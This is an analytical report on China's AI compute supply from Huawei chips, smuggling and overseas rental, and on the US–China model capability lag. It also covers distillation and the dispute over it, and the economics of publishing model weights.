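China obtained about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US controls on it took full effect, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung supplied 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 rule and its compliance date. Each Huawei 910C chip needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. China's main memory maker, CXMT, looked likely to produce only 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. China's largest foundry,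 SMIC, could make logic dies for far more chips. Patel and colleagues therefore expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 unless it could smuggle in more memory.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half of them will be a new model, the 950PR, which probably uses a slower kind of memory that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT can already make in volume. Another 430,000 will rely on stockpiled and smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only about 240,000 on HBM made in China. The 950PR is reasonably good at processing a user's prompt but worse at generating the reply, which depends more on memory bandwidth.

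Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100e. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated 4% for 2026, generously assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips. If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, which Epoch considers implausible, it would reach only 11%.

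Developers also get less out of an Ascend than its specifications suggest, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends and went back to Nvidia, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Things may be improving, as the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

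### Chips rented abroad

Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that ByteDance also planned to use 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia and was considering about 7,000 in Indonesia. Tencent's deal and ByteDance's Malaysian and Indonesian projects total roughly 140,000 H100e, far below ChinaTalk's estimate of 1,026,000 for the whole rental channel.

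The rest of ChinaTalk's figure comes from other clusters and from a multiplier for unreported deals. The largest of these clusters is one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor. The multiplier is necessary because cloud companies don't publish this information, but it is little more than a guess. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would tell him.

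King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, starts from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide through 2025 and subtracts chips sold to China and to companies that don't rent them out, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting the compute that American frontier labs use, and then some of the sales to smaller buyers, leaves about 9 million H100e that Chinese companies could in principle rent. King's lower bound, about 670,000, is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported.

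The 9 million figure is the size of the whole rental market, which serves customers around the world, so it is a poor measure of China's share. King thinks China's share is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. It could be higher because some deals never become public, and ChinaTalk's figure of one million falls within the range.

Chinese developers seem able to use these chips for large training runs, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models this way. ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data between countries. But during training, chips exchange data constantly with other chips in the same cluster, so their distance from engineers in Beijing hardly matters. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

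### Adding up the channels

Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch's gives a total of about 3.05 million H100e. The table keeps the other three channels fixed.

| Smuggled (H100e) | Chips in China | Including overseas rental | Smuggled share of chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (Epoch, low) | 1.66 million | 2.68 million | 18% |
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 1.82 million | 2.84 million | 25% |
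| 660,000 (Epoch, median) | 2.03 million | 3.05 million | 33% |
| 1,600,000 (Epoch, high) | 2.97 million | 3.99 million | 54% |

Epoch's median is 22% of China's total compute when overseas rental is included. Epoch describes the share as roughly a third, which is true only if the total is limited to chips inside China.

Going from the bottom of Epoch's range for smuggled chips to the top raises China's total by about half, to 4 million H100e. That would still be less than the 5 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes to Google alone.

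ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for its total, which matches the sums of the four channels' low ends and high ends. Adding the ends this way is correct only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, some cancel out, and the range is roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

Nick Corvino checked the total in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, without seeing Zakaria's figure until both had finished. He estimated that running services such as China's chatbots, business software and recommendation systems takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running nonstop. Assuming that working inference chips are busy 55% of the time, this requires 431,000 H100s. Training adds about 128,000, which he calculated from the computing hours DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, bringing the sum to roughly 558,000 H100e. Corvino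 then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million H100e.

This almost exactly matches Zakaria's total, which Corvino rounds to 2.7 million although the four channels add up to 2.84 million. The match isn't strong confirmation, because Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

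The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 20% is meant to cover every reason a chip might be idle, including waiting between requests, but the 55% already accounts for that waiting. Dividing only the compute that is actually running, about 237,000 H100e for inference and a yearly average of 34,000 for training, by 20% gives around 1.4 million, which is half the published figure and less than the supply-side estimate for chips inside China.

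Chinese official figures are also below that supply-side estimate, though they may not be reliable. Tao (2025) reports in *China's AI compute centers* that the country had 788 exaflops of AI compute by June 2025, measured in 16-bit operations. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so this is about 800,000 H100e. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put the figure at 1,590 exaflops by the end of the year, or about 1.6 million H100e if it used the same format. A doubling in six months is hard to believe, and the two figures may not count the same machines.

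Some chips could also be counted twice. If Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips are in a Southeast Asian data centre serving Chinese customers, they belong under rental, but Epoch's model counts some of them as smuggled. Removing all of them would lower the total by at most 111,000 H100e, or less than 4%. An Ascend chip with smuggled Samsung high-bandwidth memory belongs only under Chinese chips, so adding a separate entry for the memory would count the same compute twice.

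Epoch publishes two estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute that seem to conflict because they count different chips. One is that Chinese customers own just over 5%, and the other is that about 10% has ended up in China since 2022. The 5% covers only the chips that Nvidia, AMD and Huawei are thought to have sold to Chinese buyers, so it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. The 10% comes from customs records, which can include chips that no manufacturer reported selling to China.

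### What a different unit does to the total

H100e measures arithmetic speed, and changing the measure can change the total by more than any of the disputes over smuggling. The clearest example is the H20, which counts as 0.15 H100e, although ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving a trained model because its memory is so fast. If every H20 counted as one H100, legal imports would rise from 463,000 to about 1.7 million, and China's total would be above 4 million. A figure closer to this higher count is probably better for judging whether Chinese companies can serve their users.

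The Ascend 910C provides less compute to developers who train in 8-bit arithmetic than its usual rating implies. It has no built-in support for 8-bit training, so Epoch compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's 16-bit speed and rates it at about 0.77 H100e. An H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so for a developer who trains in 8-bit, the 910C counts as only about 0.38 H100e. Using this lower rating would take 250,000 H100e off China's total.

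The estimate for the Supermicro case depends slightly on which version of the B200 is counted. Epoch uses the version that Nvidia sells in racks, rated at 2.5 H100e. Using the standard version, rated at 2.3, lowers the estimate from 141,000 H100e to about 131,000.

Epoch has since introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on that index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Counting in H100e therefore understates how much newer chips have improved for inference, and China has had less access to those chips.

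### What reached China in 2026

Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, forecast that China would acquire compute equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips (around 800,000 H100e) in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000 B300s. He expected about 60% of it to be legally imported H200s and about 25% to be Huawei's Ascends. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that Huawei had made abroad through intermediaries.

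The H200s would have numbered about 480,000, but few had arrived by late July. Nvidia's H200 sales to China in the quarter ending July 26 were less than $890 million, or fewer than 36,000 chips at about $25,000 each. No published count covers the months since. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion as Chinese companies looked for alternatives to Nvidia.

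Grunewald's total may still turn out about right, because Epoch now estimates Huawei's Ascend chips at 880,000 H100e, far more than the roughly 200,000 he expected. But H200s suit both training and inference, while half of Huawei's chips this year have slow memory and all of them need software that is less familiar to developers.

Demand has probably grown much faster than supply. Corvino estimates that China would need about 11 million H100e by the end of 2026 if inference use grew fivefold, in line with recent global growth. Even if his method overstates the need by half, Huawei's output for the year covers only a small part of the increase. Chinese companies would have to use their chips more efficiently, rent many more abroad just as the November rule restricts that, or turn customers away.

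## Turning compute into capability

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Analysts usually express the effect of having less compute as a capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of ability and another developer's best model matching it.

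### Measuring the lag

The lag can only be measured if all the models are on one scale. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, so scores can be compared even between models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.

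The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model then available and found the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

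Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are uncertain, so Epoch AI re-estimates them many times from resampled benchmark results and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. By this rule, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The rule is generous to open models, and the four-month lag would be six months if Epoch required the open model to have the higher score.

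The measured lag also depends on which release the analyst counts from, because capability rises in jumps as new models come out. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 came out in April 2026 with a score of 149.9, almost exactly matching GPT-5's. That puts it eight months behind, counting from GPT-5's release. But no American model was clearly better than GPT-5 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and counting from that release gives a lag of less than five months.

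Later estimates for 2026 also disagree. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, using benchmarks in five domains. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 lagged by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, but by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Another blogger, thezvi, guessed six months in *On Kimi K3*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) reported a possible lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

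All of these estimates measure how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability. An analyst can also estimate how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current ability. This forward-looking gap is longer than the backward-looking one if the leader is improving faster than the follower. By extending the trend lines, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, about 11 months after it appeared. The same trend lines put the backward-looking gap at six months.

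Epoch warns that its figures may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public tests. Closed labs also do not always release their best models.

Newspapers often give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%.

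In early 2026 the best open models were eight ECI points behind the frontier on average, or about 5% of the leading score at the time. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so this seemingly small gap is about seven months of progress.

### A formula for the lag

Effective compute is the number of operations used to develop a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A new method that produces the same model with half the operations doubles the effective compute of everyone who uses it.

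Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows g-fold every year, and that a follower has the same algorithms but only 1/k of the compute. The follower reaches today's frontier once its effective compute has grown k-fold. If it grows as fast as the frontier does, this takes T years, where:

g^T = k, so T = ln k ÷ ln g

The growth rate g combines growth in raw compute with improvement in algorithms, and Epoch's model database allows a rough estimate of both. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in early 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. Google's Gemma 3 27B, released two years after GPT-4, scored higher with a ninth of the training compute, which implies that algorithms improved at least threefold a year. Multiplying four by three gives g = 12.

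Algorithms may be improving much faster than that. Gemma 3 27B also matched Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released only nine months earlier, with about a twelfth of the compute. This would mean an improvement of more than 25-fold a year, but Epoch labels its compute figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet speculative, and Google had larger models for Gemma to learn from. An intermediate rate of seven- or eightfold a year gives g = 30.

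| Follower's share of frontier compute | k | Lag if g = 12 | Lag if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a third | 3.3 | 5.8 months | 4.2 months |
| A tenth | 10 | 11.1 months | 8.1 months |
| A twentieth | 20 | 14.5 months | 10.6 months |

Doubling the compute gap adds ln 2 ÷ ln g years to the lag, whatever the initial gap, where g is the annual growth factor. That is 3.3 months if g is 12 and 2.4 months if g is 30. A chip rule that halved a developer's compute should therefore delay its models by two to three months. Epoch has two rules for counting open models, and the measured lag differs by two months between them, so even a severe loss of chips could be hard to see in the data.

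The lag also shrinks when effective compute grows faster (a higher g), even if the follower's effective compute stays the same fraction of the leader's. A developer with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is 11 months behind at g = 12 and eight months behind at g = 30. A shorter lag in 2026 than in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that the controls have stopped working.

### Where the formula fails

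The formula assumes that developers with equal compute get equal results. Grok 3 and DeepSeek's R1 came out within a month of each other in early 2025 with almost the same ECI score, but Epoch estimates that Grok 3 took 87 times as much training compute. Epoch thinks xAI's models are probably inefficient for their size. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of its compute, so the largest training runs are not a reliable guide to the frontier. The fourfold growth in raw compute may therefore overstate growth at the labs with the best models.

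A company's total spending can include the cost of serving customers, and Anthropic has far more customers than Zhipu, so the gap in spending may exaggerate the gap in research compute. But final training runs give a similar ratio in some cases. Epoch estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5.

The assumption that k stays constant may not hold either. If the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the follower's only tenfold, a tenfold gap becomes 14.4-fold after two years, and the lag rises from 11.1 months to 12.9. Epoch guesses that the overall gap between Chinese and American labs has not changed much so far, but expects it to widen in the near term as American companies build data centres with millions of chips. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the capability gap may already be widening.

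Some advances come in sudden jumps rather than through steady growth. The reasoning models OpenAI introduced in September 2024 brought a much larger gain in efficiency than most new methods do, and any lab that learned the technique could make the same jump. Epoch thinks AI systems that speed up AI research could instead widen the lag, even if the compute gap stays the same, because the companies with the most chips can run the most copies of the best models.

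Comparing release dates adds a further error, because companies choose when to publish their models. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. A Chinese lab that publishes as soon as training ends will seem closer to the frontier than it is.

Zhipu provides a rough check on the formula. If it had a twentieth of the leaders' compute, the formula predicts a lag of 10.6 to 14.5 months. Its GLM-5.1 trailed by five to eight months, depending on the counting rule. Some of the difference is probably error in k, but compute-poor developers can also catch up in ways the formula leaves out. Epoch considers three: better algorithms, copied ideas and distillation. Each shortens the lag only to the extent that it helps compute-poor developers more than compute-rich ones, because equal gains in efficiency leave the ratio between them unchanged.

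### Inventing better algorithms

DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab that makes up for a lack of chips with better methods. It devised multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, and GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that uses less compute. Developers with little compute can also take more risks, because a failed experiment with an unusual design wastes much less when the training run is small. Ji and Pedone report in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that Steve Hou, head of research at the financial data firm Silicon Data, sees "genuine algorithmic innovations" in Kimi K3 too.

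But finding new algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test whether ideas still work at a large scale. The modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Rich labs can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Some innovations, including the Transformer, also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Epoch concludes that algorithmic progress may favour labs with more compute.

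This limits the argument that export controls backfire by forcing Chinese labs to become efficient. If a shortage leads a lab to a method that halves the compute it needs, the method offsets one halving of its chip supply, which equals two to three months under the formula. If the lab then publishes the method, as DeepSeek usually does, American labs can use it on their much larger clusters, and the original gap returns.

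### Copying other labs' ideas

Economists call it a spillover when a company's research benefits others who did not pay for it. Ideas pass between AI labs through published papers, conversation and researchers who change jobs. Learning that something is possible can be enough to start rivals working on it.

Epoch's most detailed case comes from biology. In 2021 a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts protein structures, within seven months of the release of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing only the outline of its design. RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2 but scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Epoch thinks AlphaFold 2 was probably more efficient, given its higher accuracy.

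Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI introduced o1. Epoch estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses, very roughly, that o1 took ten times as many.

Epoch doubts that spillovers can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Research on other industries suggests that when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by only 2% to 3%. Even a lab that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy what works.

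Compute-rich labs benefit from spillovers too. They can study any open model in detail, and they hire researchers from universities and smaller companies. Publishing weights and papers may therefore help the leaders almost as much as it helps other followers.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Originally, the term meant that the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Most people now also use it for training on the teacher's finished answers, which are usually all that an outside customer gets.

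DeepSeek tested the method by having its own R1 write about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and using them to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch compares the results on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The size shown for R1 counts only active parameters.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
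|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The benefit of distillation depends heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% on AIME and GPQA. The smallest model scored little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing on its four-choice questions. Epoch calculates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for a given GPQA score. Judging by MATH alone would therefore understate how much compute still matters.

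The Qwen models had also gone through a long training run before being trained on R1's answers. Epoch estimates that Alibaba used 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train Qwen2.5-14B. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model therefore needed about 40% as much compute as R1, and it scored 10 to 12 points lower on AIME and GPQA.

Epoch looked for compute savings from distillation that hold across a broad range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training combined distillation with other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them, and users comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on questions that depend on recalling facts. Epoch concludes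 that distillation probably saves compute several-fold, but not tenfold.

If distillation cuts the compute a developer needs by a factor of three, a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute can match one with about a third, so the compute gap k falls from 10 to 3.3. The lag then falls from 11.1 months to 5.8 if g is 12, and from 8.1 months to 4.2 if g is 30. Epoch measured a lag of four to six months for open models in 2026, depending on the counting rule.

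The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since other assumptions give the same answer. With no distillation at all, a tenfold gap would produce a six-month lag if g were 100. The measured lag alone therefore cannot show whether a Chinese lab gains a great deal from distillation or works in a field where algorithms improve very quickly.

Distillation cannot take a developer past the model it learns from, and developers still need chips for the large-scale reinforcement learning that makes a model reason well on many kinds of task. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert describes the benefits as "very jagged". A lab that lacks a good training process for some skill can gain a lot from a little distilled data, but most distillation uses a strong model to clean up and process existing text.

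Kimi K3's uneven results fit this description. In July 2026, it ranked first in a test of front-end coding but solved only about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved nearly 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. These results also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot concentrated its limited compute on coding.

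### The accusations and the replies

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling closed American models on a huge scale without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that labs routinely apply to their own models, but objects to competitors distilling Claude in breach of its terms of service.

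In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his view that these let foreign companies release models that only appear to match American ones, at a fraction of the cost. China's embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments.

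In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had found. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not responded to their request for comment when the article appeared.

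On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (as Z.AI). According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic published its own figures that month, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists by company. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so daily averages make them easier to compare.

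| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These volumes would be large enough to matter. Using Lambert's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, Epoch puts Alibaba's total at about 1.5 trillion tokens, hundreds of times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. But a count of exchanges doesn't show how much better the resulting models became. Only Anthropic can see the traffic, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese strategy is much stronger than Epoch's finding that it cuts the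 compute needed several-fold, because a developer would still need most of the ordinary training process.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. The defence is partly correct. Ji and Pedone report that the American lab Thinking Machines fine-tuned its Inkling model on outputs from Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic restricts what customers may do with Claude and does not offer it in China. The ministry's reply does not address the alleged breach of Anthropic's terms.

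ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the Chinese company's researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Comparing ByteDance with a start-up such as Moonshot would not isolate the effect of distillation, because ByteDance also has far more computing capacity.

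### Countermeasures and their likely effect

Anthropic added safeguards to Claude in 2026. In October it said that, in early results, distillers collected 90% to 99% less data and 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which record how a model works through a problem. Some developers had to update their software because of the safeguards, and the filters could block harmless requests, though Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The White House also planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences.

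The formula gives a rough upper limit on the effect of such measures. If they removed the whole threefold saving, k would return from 3.3 to 10, and the lag would grow by about four months at g = 30 or five at g = 12, more than if a developer's chips were halved. The real effect should be smaller, because Chinese labs keep their existing models and can learn from each other's open models, and because Anthropic's safeguards protect only Anthropic's models.

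Anthropic's safeguards took hold around September 2026, and the deadline for existing overseas rentals falls in February 2027. If Chinese models drop further behind during 2027, both changes could be responsible, and the lag in months will not show how much each contributed. ByteDance could help separate the two effects. If the reports about its ban are true, the safeguards should not affect it, but the rental rule should, because it has trained its models in Southeast Asian data centres.

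## Why a developer short of chips might publish its weights

A lab that has trained a model can sell access to it, publish the weights, or do both. The lab's compute largely determines how good the model is but does not settle this choice. Economists studied a similar decision in software long before language models existed.

### Giving a product away for profit

In 2002 the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole asked why people give away code that takes work to write. They argued that programmers gain a reputation that helps them find jobs and funding, and that companies can profit from complementary products, such as support or hardware, that customers buy alongside the free code. They expected giving code away to appeal most to a company that is too small to compete in the main market or is losing to the leader there, since it gives up few sales.

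A small Chinese lab fits that description well. But the obvious complement to a free AI model is a paid service that runs it, and a lab without enough chips can provide only a limited amount of the service that is supposed to pay for the model.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, treat openness as a game in two periods:

1. An incumbent developer sets a high or low fee per unit of use. It also picks a level of openness, η, a single number that covers weights, documentation, tools and licence terms.
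2. A deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. This costs cQ² ÷ (1 + η), so openness makes adaptation cheaper. More effort makes a better product, which people use more.
3. In the second period an entrant offers a rival model at the low fee, and the deployer picks whichever model earns it more.

Openness increases use of the incumbent's model in the first period, but published tools and know-how also make the entrant's model cheaper to adapt. What the deployer learns about the incumbent's model helps only with that model, which gives the deployer a reason to stay. If the incumbent matches the entrant's low fee, the deployer stays when kQ ≥ η, where k measures the strength of this learning and Q and η are first-period values.

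The incumbent has three sensible strategies. In "Harvest", it charges the high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that the deployer will leave. In "Defend", it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to retain the deployer. In "Dominate", it charges the low fee, which brings in more use and therefore more learning, so it can keep the deployer while opening the model further. With one set of values from the paper (revenue of 5 per unit of use, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, c = 1 and a maximum openness of 1.5), the incumbent's profits are:

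| Learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.5 |
| 0.21 | 7.81 | 8.05 | 7.46 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

As learning gets stronger, openness falls and then rises. A developer whose customers can switch models easily has little to protect, so it should publish everything, whether or not it has chips.

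These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one deployer, that it considers only its current profit, that the two models are equally capable, and that the incumbent can serve any amount of demand. A rough adjustment for the case k = 0.21 shows how much the last assumption matters. With unlimited chips, full openness earns the incumbent 3.6 more than Defend in the first period and 3.8 less in the second. If the incumbent has only enough chips to serve one unit of use, it sells that unit at any level of openness, so the gain disappears, and the loss shrinks to at most 0.5. A shortage therefore removes most of the reason to restrict the model and all of the reason to publish it, unless publishing brings benefits that the game leaves out.

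*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a "generalist" builds a model and chooses how open to make it, and a "specialist" fine-tunes it. Openness moves the cost of running the model to the specialist and improves the generalist's reputation, but the generalist gives up a share of the revenue. In this game, generalists with strong models usually keep them closed, because those models sell well without anyone else's improvements.

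In an example with invented values, the generalist gets half the revenue from a closed model, reputation is worth 60% of the revenue from the finished model, and running the model costs 10%. If the only choices are fully open and almost fully closed, the generalist does better by opening any model whose initial performance is below 0.34 on the paper's scale. If only the generalist's running cost rises to 40%, the cut-off rises to 0.54, so the generalist would publish stronger models too. If the cost rises to 40% for both the generalist and the specialist, the cut-off reaches only 0.36, because specialists invest less in a model that is expensive to run. Scarcity therefore favours openness in this game mainly when other companies still have plenty of chips, as under export controls but not in a worldwide shortage.

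### Borrowing other companies' chips

A rough calculation can show the scale of the problem Moonshot faced in July 2026, when it had to stop taking subscribers for Kimi K3. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 208 billion operations, so an H100 at peak speed could handle about 9,500 tokens a second. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the calculation below assumes 500 tokens a second, about 5% of the peak, counting both tokens read and tokens written.

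Suppose a lab has 20,000 H100e and uses half of them to serve customers:

10,000 chips × 500 tokens × 86,400 seconds = 432 billion tokens a day

A customer who runs a coding agent all day might use 5 million tokens, mostly because the agent keeps rereading its earlier work. At that rate, the lab could serve about 86,000 such customers, and it would need about 116,000 H100e to serve a million. If the lab publishes the weights and outside companies run the model on 50,000 H100e, they can serve another 432,000 customers without using any of the lab's chips. The customer numbers depend heavily on the assumed speed, but at any speed the outside companies would serve five times as many customers as the lab.

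Publishing could also free chips for research. If the lab stopped serving customers altogether, its research compute would double, a gain of two to three months by the lag formula, but it would lose its main source of income.

The plan's main weakness is revenue. K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If 95% of the tokens are input, the average price is $3.60 per million, and the lab's 10,000 serving chips bring in about $570 million a year. That estimate is probably too high, since developers usually charge less for text that a model has already read. The outside hosts would earn five times as much as the lab, and under an ordinary open licence the lab would get none of that money.

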